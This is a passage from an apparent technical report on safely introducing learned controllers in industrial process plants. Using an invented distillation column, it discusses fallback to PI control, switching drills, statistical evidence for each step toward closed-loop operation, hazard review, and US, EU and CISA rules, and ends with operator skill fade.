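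Plants can also make the handback harder by reducing their safety margins. Suppose the column must stay no more than 1 °C above its original target. The PI controller keeps it within 0.8 °C of target and the learned controller within 0.3 °C, so the plant raises the target by 0.5 °C. If the PI controller takes over with the new target, the column can exceed the limit by 0.3 °C. The handback must also restore the old target. The refinery that narrowed its flash-point margin for diesel has the same problem whenever its learned controller is off.

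Some faults disable both the learned controller and its backup. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how a system behaves, so that a backup designed for the healthy system no longer works. On the column, a sticking steam valve would impair the PI controller as much as the learned one. At Yokkaichi, operators ran the column by hand before the learned controller took over, so the fallback also depends on whether they can still do so.

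The Boeing 777 suggests a stricter operating envelope, which should include only conditions from which prior control can recover, even if the learned controller performs well in others. Engineers can look for problems by logging the first move that the waiting PI controller would make. They can't detect problems from its output alone, because the reset keeps it equal to the current steam setpoint.

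### Repeated switching

In the traditional Simplex design, the baseline controller keeps control permanently once it takes over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) notes that relatively little work had addressed switching back. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the decision module can restore the advanced controller once the system is safe and stable.

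That condition is not enough on the example column. If a rule removes the unstable learned controller (gain of 3, clamp of 2 t/h either side of normal) when the temperature is 0.5 °C off target, the PI controller settles the column to within 0.05 °C in about 40 minutes, and the DCS then restores the learned controller. The swings take about 80 minutes to reach 0.5 °C again. The DCS would switch the learned controller off about 12 times a day, but the plant could still report it as in service two-thirds of the time.

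A limit on the number of automatic returns would stop this cycle. The rule for returning can also depend on the trigger. The learned controller might return automatically after a lost connection once its heartbeat has been steady for an hour, but after a broken constraint an engineer should find the cause before it returns.

The learned controller also needs a smooth start. If its inputs include past temperatures and steam setpoints, it needs the values from when the PI controller was in control. In the system Gu and colleagues describe, a restarted service can replay the stored data to fill its memory before it goes live.

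### Drills

CISA's joint guidance calls for thresholds at which a plant defaults to non-AI systems. It also recommends that operators update their safety and incident response procedures to cover the new ways an AI system can fail and how to bypass or replace it. Plant staff can test the fallback by deliberately causing each trigger, first on a simulator and then on the real column in calm conditions, with an operator ready to step in.

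| What the team does | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Stops the learned controller's program | The PI controller takes over within 15 minutes, without a jump in the steam |
| Freezes the temperature value that both controllers receive | The steam ramps to its safe value and an alarm sounds |
| Gives the learned controller two contradictory constraints | The PI controller takes over at the next cycle |
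| Freezes the software, then presses the operator's button | The PI controller takes over at once |
| Restarts the learned controller after a "no return" trip | The DCS ignores its setpoints until somebody re-enables it |

The team should record the delay, the largest jump in steam, the largest temperature error and the time the column takes to settle. Each recording should cover at least two hours after the switch, because a steam move takes 105 minutes to have its full effect.

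Drills in calm conditions test the switch more than they test the PI controller. To find out whether the PI controller can cope, the team also has to start some drills near the edge of the operating envelope, with the steam close to its clamp and an unusual feed. The team can try the worst combinations on the simulator, using several values for the gain and dead time. Twenty identical drills add little, because the same software will probably respond the same way each time. Varying the trigger and the starting conditions is more useful, as is repeating the drills after somebody replaces a transmitter, retunes a loop or updates the DCS.

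## How much evidence each step up needs

A drill can show that the PI controller takes over when it should. It cannot show whether the learned controller saves steam, or how often it will cause harm. People who call a controller "proven" may mean any of these claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- The controller works as built. It answers on time, stays within its limits and hands back control when it should. Engineers can test this in days, because they can cause most of the relevant conditions on purpose.
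- The controller improves the process. To show this, the plant has to compare it with prior control under similar conditions, usually for weeks or months.
- The controller is rarely dangerous. Operating experience alone can take years to show this, because engineers have to wait for events that may never happen.

The 35-day run at Yokkaichi was good evidence that the controller worked as built. Although no operator took over, the run was far too short to show much about rare accidents.

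### Criteria for each step

The table gives a question, a measure and a reason to stop for each step up. The team should set the numbers before a stage begins, because otherwise it will be tempted to accept whatever the controller achieves.

| Step up | Question | Measure | Reason to stop or go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator to shadow mode | Does the controller cope with every simulated plant that fits the records? | Broken limits and recovery time over a range of gains and dead times | It becomes unstable in a plausible simulated plant |
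| Shadow to advisory mode | Do the data, software and limits work, and do the moves make sense? | Missing or late answers; sensitivity tests; unexplained disagreements | The model responds in the wrong direction |
| Advisory to operator-approved mode | Do accepted moves have the predicted effect? | Predicted and measured effects, in calm and disturbed hours separately | Refusals rise, or operators turn out to be right about them |
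| Operator-approved mode to closed loop within tight limits | Will the loop be stable when software makes every move in full? | Calculated stability margin; fallback drills | A drill fails, or operators approve seeded errors |
| Tight to wider limits | Is the loop stable, and better than prior control? | On-off trial; share of moves that the limiter cuts | Swings grow, or there is no benefit |
| Wider limits to routine use | Is harm rare in all seasons and with all feeds? | Clean days in each condition; near misses | A serious event, or a change to the plant or controller |

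Published criteria are much less specific. The companies at Yokkaichi have given no threshold for passing their engineering review, satisfying the veteran operators or ending the six months of advice. Imubit's and Google's accounts of moving from advice to closed loop give none either.

For the chiller project, Luo and colleagues do not report what score on the sensitivity tests was good enough to deploy a new model. They say the facility manager expected the learned controller to match the existing rules within a few weeks. At one sample every 5 minutes, that left the team only a few thousand samples to learn from.

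Chevron's approach to MPC is more systematic. Dennis Cima of Chevron, interviewed by McMillan and Weiner (2013) in *The Route to Model Predictive Control Success*, describes standard statistical methods for estimating benefits, so that different sites report on the same basis. Staff check the performance figures for outliers and bad inputs before managers see them. Cima also recommends making skill with MPC part of operator certification. He gives no threshold that a controller must meet before it goes into service.

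Engineering bodies have concentrated on measuring savings. *Validation of methods to estimate the uncertainty of buildings energy savings* (2026) names two main references, the International Performance Measurement and Verification Protocol and Guideline 14 from ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers. Both stress accurately estimating the uncertainty in any claimed saving. Such estimates help a plant judge a controller's benefit, but they don't establish when the controller should be allowed to act alone.

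The few numerical criteria come from research proposals. BALLAST, the security system, sets a period of 14 days in shadow mode, and the papermaking study sets a minimum score of 0.8. Neither number comes from experience with learned controllers in working plants, so a plant should have its own reasons for adopting them.

### Measuring the benefit with an on-off trial

An on-off trial switches one plant back and forth between the learned controller and prior control. The chiller project that Luo and colleagues published in 2022 is still a good model. They alternated the controllers daily for three months at each site. Because a week has an odd number of days, each controller ran about equally often on every day of the week. They dropped the two hours after each handover and grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and building load. They then compared the controllers only within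 each group and weighted each group by the time the plant spent in it.

An invented example shows why the grouping matters. Suppose the learned controller happened to get more of the cool weather:

| Weather | Hours under rules | Hours under learned controller | Energy per hour under rules | Energy per hour under learned controller | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cool | 500 | 700 | 100 kWh | 88 kWh | 12% |
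| Hot | 500 | 300 | 200 kWh | 190 kWh | 5% |

The ungrouped averages are 150 and 118.6 kWh per hour, an apparent saving of 21 percent, but grouping lowers the estimate to 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 5 = 9.2 percent.

The learned controller saved about 9 percent of the energy at one site and 13 percent at the other. Trane's rules had been tuned beforehand, so the saving might be larger at an average building. But both trials took place between the cool and warm seasons, and the controller did best in cool weather and at low load, so the saving could be smaller over a whole year with a hot summer. The team also retrained the model every day and fixed software during the trials, so the savings came from a series of controllers rather than a single one.

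Luo and colleagues give no margin of error. The 288 control steps in a day do not count as 288 independent results, because they share the same weather, load and equipment. Suppose daily energy use still varies by 10 percent (one standard deviation) after correction for weather and load. With n days under each controller, the 95 percent margin of error is about

1.96 × 10% × √(2/n)

In a three-month trial that runs each controller for 45 days, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points, so a 9 percent saving is clear. With one week each, the margin is more than 10 points, and the same saving could be chance. A plant aiming for a 3 percent saving needs to run each controller for about 85 days just to bring the margin down to the size of the saving.

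Choosing the controller at random each day protects against patterns that strict alternation could match, such as a tank that operators fill every second day. *Demonstrating the reliability of randomized measurement and verification for switchable control retrofits* tested random switching on two years of data from 639 buildings, with the effect of a simulated control change added. Compared with the usual before-and-after method, random switching typically took 36 weeks instead of 104, and the median improvement in accuracy was 74 percent. It was also much less affected by unrelated changes, such as a change in the number of people in the building. Most savings figures for chemical plants and refineries come from before-and-after comparisons, which such changes can distort.

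A team that checks the results every week and stops when they look good will overestimate the benefit. The Center for the Built Environment's *Novel M&V* (2024), the published code for an earlier trial of random switching in Chicago, uses a sequential test with stopping criteria that the analysts define in advance.

The design of a trial can affect the reported saving more than the controller does. *Field demonstration of predictive heating control for an all-electric house* (2024) reviewed 12 field studies of advanced heating and cooling control, which reported savings of 2 to 50 percent. Only five lasted more than two weeks. Studies that controlled whole buildings and used a measured baseline reported average savings of 15 percent. Studies that missed one of these two conditions averaged 26 or 36 percent, depending on which one they missed. A simulated baseline is a poor substitute for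 a measured one because even very good building models are often wrong by 15 percent or more, which is about as large as the saving being measured.

When a test controls only part of a building, heat flows in from the neighboring rooms. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (2026) found that ignoring this flow can lead to large errors in the estimated savings. The same can happen in a plant. If the learned controller on the example column saves steam by sending a less pure product to the next column, that column may need extra steam. The team should therefore measure energy and quality across every unit that the controller's moves affect.

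Plants with identical units side by side can run both controllers at the same time. In *Experimental evaluation of model predictive control and fuzzy logic control*, Langner, Kovačević and colleagues did this with heating controls in three identical buildings. Weather affects all the units equally, but they have to be alike for a fair comparison. Swapping the controllers halfway would reveal a difference between the units.

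### When two runs start from different conditions

The factory heating trial that Lademann and colleagues describe in their May 2026 paper shows how hard a short live comparison can be. The learned controller did better than the rules on most measures in simulation, but not in the real factory:

| Measure | Simulation, 90 days: rules | Simulation, 90 days: learned | Live, 3 days: rules | Live, 3 days: learned |
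|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (euro cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |
| CO₂ (grams per kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |
| Average run of the heat and power units (hours, longer is better) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |

A controller that cut costs by 18 percent in simulation raised them by 4 percent in the real plant. The team had calibrated the simulator with plant data, and in a two-day check it matched measured electricity and gas use to within 6 percent. A simulator that reproduces past energy totals can still be wrong about how the plant will respond to a new way of running it.

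In the simulation, both controllers started from identical conditions. In the factory, the researchers could set the heat demand, the production mode and the electrical load, but not the starting temperatures in the heat storage. If the storage holds 10 cubic meters of water and one run begins with it 20 °C warmer, that run has about 230 kWh of extra heat. At an average heat demand of 50 kW, this would cover more than 6 percent of the demand over three days, which is larger than the cost difference between the controllers. Over 90 days it would cover only 0.2 percent.

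The researchers used measures such as cost per kWh to compare runs with different starting states and lengths. Dividing by the energy supplied does not by itself correct for a warm start, so engineers should also count the change in stored heat during each run. Even then, three days under each controller is a very small sample, and the 4 percent cost difference could easily be chance. The larger shortfall in supply temperature, 3.5 K against 1.1 K, is less likely to be chance.

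Heat storage also makes daily switching less reliable, because one controller can use heat that the other stored. Dropping the first two hours after each switch is enough for the example column, which settles in 105 minutes, but not for a tank that holds heat for a day. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) describes a remedy in which analysts combine neighboring blocks of time into longer sections, keep only those in which one controller ran throughout, and drop the beginning of each. This leaves less data, but all of it comes after a long stretch under one controller.

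### The rule of three

Suppose a learned controller causes a harmful event with probability p each day, and the days are independent. The probability of n days without an event is (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers can rule out a value of p, at 95 percent confidence, if it would make such a clean record less than 5 percent likely. The largest value they cannot rule out satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

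p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. Its general form divides −ln(1 − C) by the target rate, where C is the desired confidence. At 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) applies the general form to test mileage.

| Clean operation | Rates it excludes at 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| 35 days | More than about one event in 12 days |
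| 1 year | More than about one event in 4 months |
| 3 years | More than about one event a year |
| 4 years | More than about one event in 16 months |
| 30 years | More than about one event in 10 years |

The 35 event-free days at Yokkaichi therefore don't rule out a controller that causes one event a month on average. Such a controller would have about a 30 percent chance of running that long without an event. The four years of routine operation are much stronger evidence, although they may not all have been with the same version of the controller.

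Running the same controller on ten columns for a year gives ten column-years of data, which can be pooled if the columns are similar enough to share one rate. A vendor with dozens of sites could get useful figures this way, but only if it includes the sites that switched the controller off.

### What counts as a clean day

A day counts only if the learned controller was controlling the process and had room to adjust it. If operators had narrowed its limits too far, the day is evidence about the operators' settings. A day when an operator stepped in before a temperature limit was exceeded should not count as event-free, because another operator might have missed the problem. The team should define events in advance and include such interventions.

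Near misses are more frequent than accidents, so counting them gives results sooner. If the column passed a warning temperature about once a week under the previous control, three weeks without a warning are enough to show, at 95 percent confidence, that the rate has fallen. However, engineers need some reason to think that fewer warnings mean fewer accidents, because a controller can reduce small deviations while making a rare large one more likely.

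The log should also record the type of each failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study safety software that can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should. They find that failure counts that don't separate these types can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when analysts try to use them cautiously. For example, a single count of watchdog failures would combine needless removals of the learned controller, which waste some steam, with failures to detect a frozen controller, which can let the column overheat.

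The rule of three also assumes that every day has the same risk and that the days are independent. The 35-day Yokkaichi run took place in January and February, so it could not reveal a failure that happens only on very hot days. Days can also resemble each other when the plant runs on the same feed for a long time, and 35 of them may then provide only as much evidence as a handful of independent days. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) develops cautious estimates that do not need the independence assumption, but no method can supply evidence about conditions that did not occur during the run.

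Widening the controller's limits causes the same problem. Suppose the example column runs for a year without an event under a clamp of 0.5 t/h, and the plant then widens the clamp to 2 t/h. That year provides no evidence about steam flows that the old clamp blocked. If the controller uses the newly allowed range on one day in ten, another year without an event adds only about 36 relevant days, which is enough to rule out only rates above about one event in 12 such days.

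After an event, the team may want to fix the cause and restart the count from zero. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites earlier work by Littlewood and Wright showing that it is more cautious to keep the failure and the past successes in the count and assume that the fix changed nothing. With one event on record, the 3 in the rule of three becomes about 4.7. If the event came after six months, showing a rate below one a year then takes 4.2 more years without an event, compared with three after a restart. If it came after more than about 21 months, restarting requires a longer wait by this calculation, so a careful plant would use whichever wait is longer.

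### Confidence from past safe operation

Plants cannot wait three years before each step, and they usually know something about a controller before it runs. Bayesian methods combine this prior knowledge with the operating record. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) presents such a method for self-driving vehicles that go into service gradually. The method estimates the probability that the next period will pass without an accident, rather than the accident rate over a whole lifetime.

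Their method needs one judgment in advance, the probability P that the system has no dangerous fault at all. If it has one, nobody knows how often it causes accidents. Let x be the probability that a faulty system would have got through the past period cleanly, and let the next period be k times as long. After a clean past period, the probability of a clean next one is

R = (P + (1 − P) x^(1+k)) / (P + (1 − P) x)

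The method uses the value of x that makes R lowest, which represents a fault rare enough to have stayed hidden so far but frequent enough to show up later. With P = 0.9 and k = 5, R has a minimum of 94 percent when x is about 0.69, so one clean year would give 94 percent confidence in five more clean years.

The next table, with values from Bishop and colleagues, shows how much prior confidence a plant needs.

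| Length of next period compared with clean past | P needed for 95% confidence | P needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 50% | 86% |
| The same | 82% | 96% |
| 5 times | 92% | 98% |
| 100 times | 95% | 99% |

The clean record can justify much of a team's confidence in the next period if that period is short. After ten clean weeks, a team that initially thought a dangerous fault was as likely as not can be 95 percent confident that the next two weeks will also be clean. For a period 100 times as long as the record, the team can be hardly more confident than its prior judgment alone would justify.

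This "confidence horizon" gets longer with every clean week, but more slowly if the number of installations is growing. With k = 5 and a fixed number of vehicles, one clean year covers the next five. If new vehicles enter service at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of time, so one clean year covers only about 1.45 more years (√6 − 1). The same calculation would apply to a vendor adding plants at a steady rate.

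The method's weak point is the choice of P. No one can credibly claim that a large neural network probably has no faults. Bishop and colleagues suggest that the claim is more plausible for a simple, well-verified safety monitor in a controlled setting such as a factory or mine. On the example column, the claim would be about the limiter and the interlocks, which must prevent harm whatever the learned controller outputs. A single accident removes all the confidence gained. The method also assumes that neither the system nor its use changes, and Bishop and colleagues warn against using summer operation to predict winter.

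*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) shows that the most pessimistic prior assumptions for one measure of safety can be optimistic for another. Engineers who conservatively calculate the chance of a year without an accident should therefore not reuse the result as a bound on the accident rate.

### How limits and evidence share the work

A small doubt about a strong safety claim can outweigh the claim itself. In a 2025 talk, Strigini (2025) considered a system with a claimed accident probability of 10⁻⁷ per mission. If there is a 10 percent chance that the analysis is wrong, and the probability is then 10⁻², the overall figure is

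0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

This is 10,000 times worse than the claim. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, use the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima to illustrate why such doubts are reasonable. The calculation builds on *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011).

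Clean operation reduces the doubt over time, while a backup claim, which holds even if the main one fails, immediately reduces the effect of that doubt. If Strigini's system had a backup claim of 10⁻⁴, the overall figure would be about 10⁻⁵. On the column, the main claim might be that the learned controller almost never makes a harmful series of moves, and the backup claim that if it does, the 0.5 t/h clamp limits the steam's effect to 1 °C.

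That backup claim justifies the first day in closed loop, when the plant has no clean days to count. Suppose a bad episode costs at most 2,000 euros in spoiled product with the narrow clamp and 50,000 euros with a clamp of 2 t/h, and the plant accepts an average loss of 200 euros a day. The plant can then tolerate one bad episode every 10 days with the narrow clamp, which takes 30 clean days to show, but only one every 250 days with the wide clamp, which takes 750 clean days.

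The plant cannot collect those 750 days before it widens the clamp, because days under the narrow clamp do not test the larger moves. It can start by widening the clamp to 1 t/h for a few day shifts, with an engineer watching, and extend the trial as clean shifts add up. Each extension risks a limited loss for a limited time. If swings appear, the plant returns to 0.5 t/h, where its earlier evidence still applies.

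Event-free operation alone cannot provide enough evidence about explosions or serious injuries. To show that the rate of such an event is below one in 10,000 years, the rule of three requires 30,000 years of operation without one. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) describes the same problem in civil aviation in the 1990s, where confidence in extreme safety had to come partly from sources other than observed safe operation. In a process plant, a formal hazard review and interlocks independent of the learned controller have to provide most of that confidence before the loop is closed.

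## Hazard review, change control and published rules

Before a learned controller writes its first setpoint, the plant has to work out and document how a wrong setpoint could hurt someone and what would prevent that. US federal law requires this for processes that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals. Rules specific to AI are mostly voluntary or not yet in force.

### A hazard review of the example column

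Suppose the example column separates flammable liquids. Too much steam makes it produce more vapor than its condenser can liquefy, and the pressure rises. The column has a high-pressure trip, which is an interlock with its own pressure sensor and steam shutoff valve. A relief valve opens if the trip fails.

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through deviations such as "more steam" or "no signal" and asks what could cause each one, what would follow and what protects against it. The table shows three causes that involve the learned controller.

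| Cause | Consequence | Independent protection |
|---|---|---|
| In unfamiliar conditions, the learned controller drives the steam to its upper clamp | At 20.5 t/h, the column gets 1 °C too warm. If somebody typed the clamp as 25.0, it gets 10 °C too warm and the pressure rises | High-pressure trip, then relief valve |
| The temperature sensor sticks at 0.2 °C below normal | The controller keeps adding steam to a column that is already warm enough | High-pressure trip, because it uses a different sensor |
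| The link to the learned controller's server fails | The last setpoint stays in force, even if the feed drops and the column needs 2 t/h less steam, which would make it 4 °C too warm | Watchdog in the DCS, then the trip |

The review also has to include the fallback. With the stuck sensor, returning to the PI controller makes things worse, because that controller has no clamp. Its integral term adds 0.06 t/h every 5 minutes, which reaches 3.6 t/h after five hours, enough to heat the column by about 7 °C.

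### Why a controller cannot be its own protection

IEC 61511 is the international standard for safety instrumented systems, such as the high-pressure trip, in the process industries. Under it, a plant can count a safeguard as protection against a failure only if the safeguard would still work when that failure occurs.

Suppose the learned controller causes a dangerous excess of steam once in 10 years, and the trip fails in 1 of 100 such cases. Leaving aside the relief valve, the column has an accident about once in 1,000 years. This rate holds even if the controller normally cuts the steam in 9 of 10 cases when the pressure starts to rise. The controller itself has failed in all the cases counted here, so nobody can rely on it to cut the steam. Counting it as a safeguard would wrongly lower the estimated rate to once in 10,000 years.

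The same applies to a safety filter that runs on the learned controller's server or uses the same model. A limiter in the DCS is more independent, but a DCS fault that opens the steam valve could also disable the limiter. For that fault, only the trip and the relief valve count as safeguards.

IEC 61511 also bars a plant from assuming that its control system will have fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, or about one every 11 years, unless the system was built to the standard's requirements. By the rule of three, a learned controller would need about 34 years of operation without a dangerous failure to support even that figure, so a few years without one don't justify removing a trip.

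### Management of change under US law

The US process-safety rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, is binding. It applies to processes with more than a threshold quantity of certain hazardous chemicals and, with some exceptions, to those with at least 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes) of flammable gas or liquid in one place. It very probably covers Big West's debutanizer in Utah, but not a plant that only chills water. eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* gives the text as of August 2026.

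The employer must have written procedures for managing changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures. These procedures must address five points before any change. For the example column, the answers might be:

- **Technical basis:** The learned controller should save steam, and the team attaches its results from the simulator, shadow mode and advisory mode.
- **Effect on safety and health:** The team attaches the hazard review.
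- **Operating procedures:** Operators get written steps for switching the controller off and for running the column after a handback.
- **Time period:** The clamp stays at 0.5 t/h either side of normal for eight weeks.
- **Authorization:** The operations manager approves the first closed-loop run and any wider clamp.

The employer must also inform and train the affected operators and maintenance staff before the change takes effect. The only exemption is for a "replacement in kind", meaning one that satisfies the design specification. A specification written for a PI controller is unlikely to describe a neural network, so a plant would struggle to claim this exemption for its first learned controller. It is less clear whether retraining that controller later would qualify.

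The rule's pre-startup safety review fits learned controllers less well. For an existing plant, the employer needs one only if the modification changes the written process safety information, such as the piping and instrument diagrams or the safe limits. A new source for the steam setpoint may or may not change those documents. The review must also take place before hazardous chemicals enter the process, but a learned controller is usually switched on in a column that already contains them. Doing the review before the controller's first write would still be sensible, because it confirms that the procedures are in place and the training is complete.

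The eCFR text also requires a hazard analysis that covers human factors and the consequences of failed controls. The team must include someone with experience of the process and someone who knows the analysis method, but nobody on it has to understand the learned controller. The team could therefore easily overlook a fault like a swapped input. The employer must update the analysis at least every five years, but a controller can go from shadow mode to wide limits in much less time, so most of the review has to happen through the change procedure.

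### The CISA guidance

On December 3, 2025, CISA and eight partner agencies published voluntary guidance that directly addresses AI in industrial control.

The agencies recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop. Taken literally, this would discourage the closed-loop operation at Yokkaichi and in Google's data centers. Elsewhere, they accept that AI may act directly, but ask for safety thresholds or readings from other sensors that bring a person in when needed. They worry that problems can escalate before operators notice, which is a greater concern for a compressor than for a column that takes almost two hours to settle.

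CISA and its partners describe testing the AI system first on dedicated test equipment, then on more realistic systems outside production, which can include real control hardware. They say the system should move to the live plant for further tests only after sufficient testing on those systems. The fallback they call for can be conventional automation or manual control.

Some of the most useful advice is that contracts should require vendors to tell customers if they find signs that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Contracts should also let the plant control when AI features are on. With the disclosure clause, a plant would learn about some of the failures that vendors leave out of their published case studies.

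The agencies' examples for supervisory control involve only warnings, predictions and recommendations. None is a controller that writes setpoints, so a plant has to work out for itself how the advice applies to closed-loop control.

### Standards on AI and functional safety

*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) covers three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in equipment that a conventional safety function protects, and as a tool for designing safety functions. The example column falls under the second use, because the learned controller runs the process and a conventional trip protects it. Putting a neural network inside the trip would move the column to the first use and make the safety case much harder.

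TR 5469 is a technical report, so it offers guidance rather than mandatory requirements, according to the certification company Nemko Digital. It therefore does not require plants to have human oversight, testing or a fallback. The TS 22440 series will succeed it. According to BSI, the British standards body, the series has the same scope, with specific details on machine learning. April 11, 2026 was the last day to comment on the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains examples of application.

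### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is binding, but its main duties apply only to systems it classifies as high-risk. These include AI safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Chemical plants and refineries are not on the list, so Preem's cracker controller in Sweden and Evonik's advisory system in Germany are probably not in this category. A controller in a district-heating plant could be. Safety components of certain products, such as some pressure equipment, can also qualify as high-risk.

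The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, changed the definition of a safety component and the dates. AI used solely for non-safety purposes such as performance optimization or automation no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A controller that saves steam may or may not count, depending on whether the assessment assumes that the trip works.

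In one example from the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a tool that predicts maintenance needs on a gas pipeline is not high-risk, partly because the existing safety systems keep working independently. The Commission also tends to treat tools that advise more leniently than tools that act. For example, a system that adjusts traffic lights is high-risk, but one that only analyzes traffic flow is not. The distinction is unclear, though, because a tool that detects anomalies in grid data appears in both categories, with slightly different descriptions. The examples accompany the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026), which are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

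For high-risk systems, Article 9 of the Act requires testing before the system goes into service, against metrics and probability thresholds that the provider sets in advance. The Act itself does not set the thresholds. Article 14 requires that people be able to intervene or bring the system to a halt in a safe state. Article 15 requires robustness and mentions backup or fail-safe plans as one way to achieve it. The 2026 amendment did not change these three articles.

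The duties start on December 2, 2027, for infrastructure and on August 2, 2028, for products. The European Union postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A system in service by then is exempt until its design changes significantly. A vendor that has sold one unit by then can keep selling the same type and model without new obligations, as long as the design stays the same. It is unclear whether controllers trained separately for each plant count as the same model.

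| Rule | Binding? | Human oversight | Testing | Reversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US process-safety rule | Yes, for covered processes | Consultation and training of employees | Pre-startup review for some changes; no specific test of a controller | Procedures for emergency shutdown; no required fallback controller |
| CISA guidance | No | Limited active control without a person in the loop | Test equipment, then realistic systems, then the live plant | Return to conventional automation or manual control |
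| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | No | No requirement | No requirement | No requirement |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | People able to intervene and stop the system | Before service, against thresholds set in advance | Halt in a safe state; backup plans are one option |

### Steps of the ladder that the rules recognize

CISA's testing sequence and the AI Act's requirement to test systems before they enter service give simulator tests the clearest support. CISA also distinguishes passive AI, whose recommendations can go through the plant's usual change process, from active AI, which influences control directly. This roughly matches the difference between advisory mode and closed-loop control.

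None of these rules requires shadow mode, operator approval of each move, or narrow limits that widen later. These steps and their length are industry custom. The amended AI Act allows real-world tests of high-risk systems under safeguards, but it does not divide those tests into levels of authority.

A plant covered by the US rule can still give the custom some legal weight, because the rule requires employers to write change procedures and follow them. If the plant approves the clamp of 0.5 t/h for eight weeks and an engineer widens it after three, the engineer has made a new change without the required review. However, the plant chose the eight weeks itself, and the rule would also have allowed one week.

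### Whether learned controllers need their own rules

The case for relying on existing process-safety rules is that hazard reviewers do not need to explain why a controller makes a bad move. Operators, PI loops and MPC controllers all make bad moves too. A trip that protects the column at any steam setpoint also protects it when a neural network chooses the setpoint. CISA and its partners recommend integrating AI the same way as any other new control technology.

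The case for separate rules starts with how learned systems fail. The European Union lists unpredictable behavior, poor robustness, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency as risks that its AI rules address in addition to product law. CISA and its partners note that current international AI standards are mostly designed for office and business computing, not industrial control. A hazard review may consider one wrong move at a time, while a learned controller can raise the steam and cut the cooling reflux at the same time. But model predictive control (MPC) can do that too, and plants have run it under the existing rules for decades.

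The EU moved AI in machines out of the AI Act's main requirements and into the separate machinery law, but the European Commission must add AI-specific safety requirements to that law by August 2028.

The existing rules seem sufficient to prevent explosions and injuries where they apply, provided that the independent protection can handle any combination of moves the controller can make. They are weaker on the evidence needed to advance to each new stage, and the US rule does not cover many large cooling plants. A modest addition to the US rule could require the review team to include someone who understands the controller, and require a written reason for the length of each trial stage.

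## Operators' attention and manual skill under closed-loop control

US process-safety law requires a plant to train its operators before a learned controller takes over. Their skills can fade afterwards because the controller makes the adjustments that used to keep them in practice. The loss may not become apparent until somebody has to run the process by hand.

### How the job changes

At Yokkaichi, operators used to adjust the two valves about 32 times in an eight-hour shift. They then spent six months judging the controller's advice, and they never took over during the first closed-loop run.

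| Stage | Operator's main task | Practice the operator still gets |
|---|---|---|
| Manual operation, with or without a controller in shadow mode | Chooses and makes each move | Choosing moves and learning from their results |
| Advisory mode | Judges each recommendation and enters it | Entering moves and seeing their results, but less practice in choosing them |
| Operator-approved mode | Approves or refuses each move | Seeing the results of moves the controller chose |
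| Closed loop | Watches for rare failures and takes over if necessary | Almost none |

If a process needs a manual takeover once a year and five operators share the work evenly, each operator faces one every five years on average, probably when something else has also gone wrong.

This matters less where an automatic controller is available as a fallback. On the example column, an operator has to choose the steam flow only if neither the learned controller nor the PI controller can run, for instance because the temperature sensor has failed. At Yokkaichi, by contrast, the learned controller replaced manual control by operators.

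### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the best-known account of this problem, argues that designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave operators the rest, which includes most abnormal situations. A plant installs a controller because it does the job better than the operators, then asks the same operators to check that it is working properly. When they have to take over, the process is probably already in trouble, so they need more skill than usual, but they have had less practice than before the controller was installed.

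Bainbridge argued that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training. She drew on earlier studies and examples from process plants and aircraft, not on an experiment of her own.

Under closed-loop control, operators may miss signals, know less about the current state of the plant, and lose manual skill. A plant has to address each of these effects separately. An alarm can alert operators to a signal they missed, but it does not maintain their ability to run a column manually, and a skilled operator can still miss a signal while looking at the wrong screen.

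### Missed signals

Bainbridge cites vigilance research published in 1950, which found that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Operators cannot keep that up for an eight-hour shift, so automatic alarms should detect rare faults. Requiring operators to log readings by hand is a poor substitute, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

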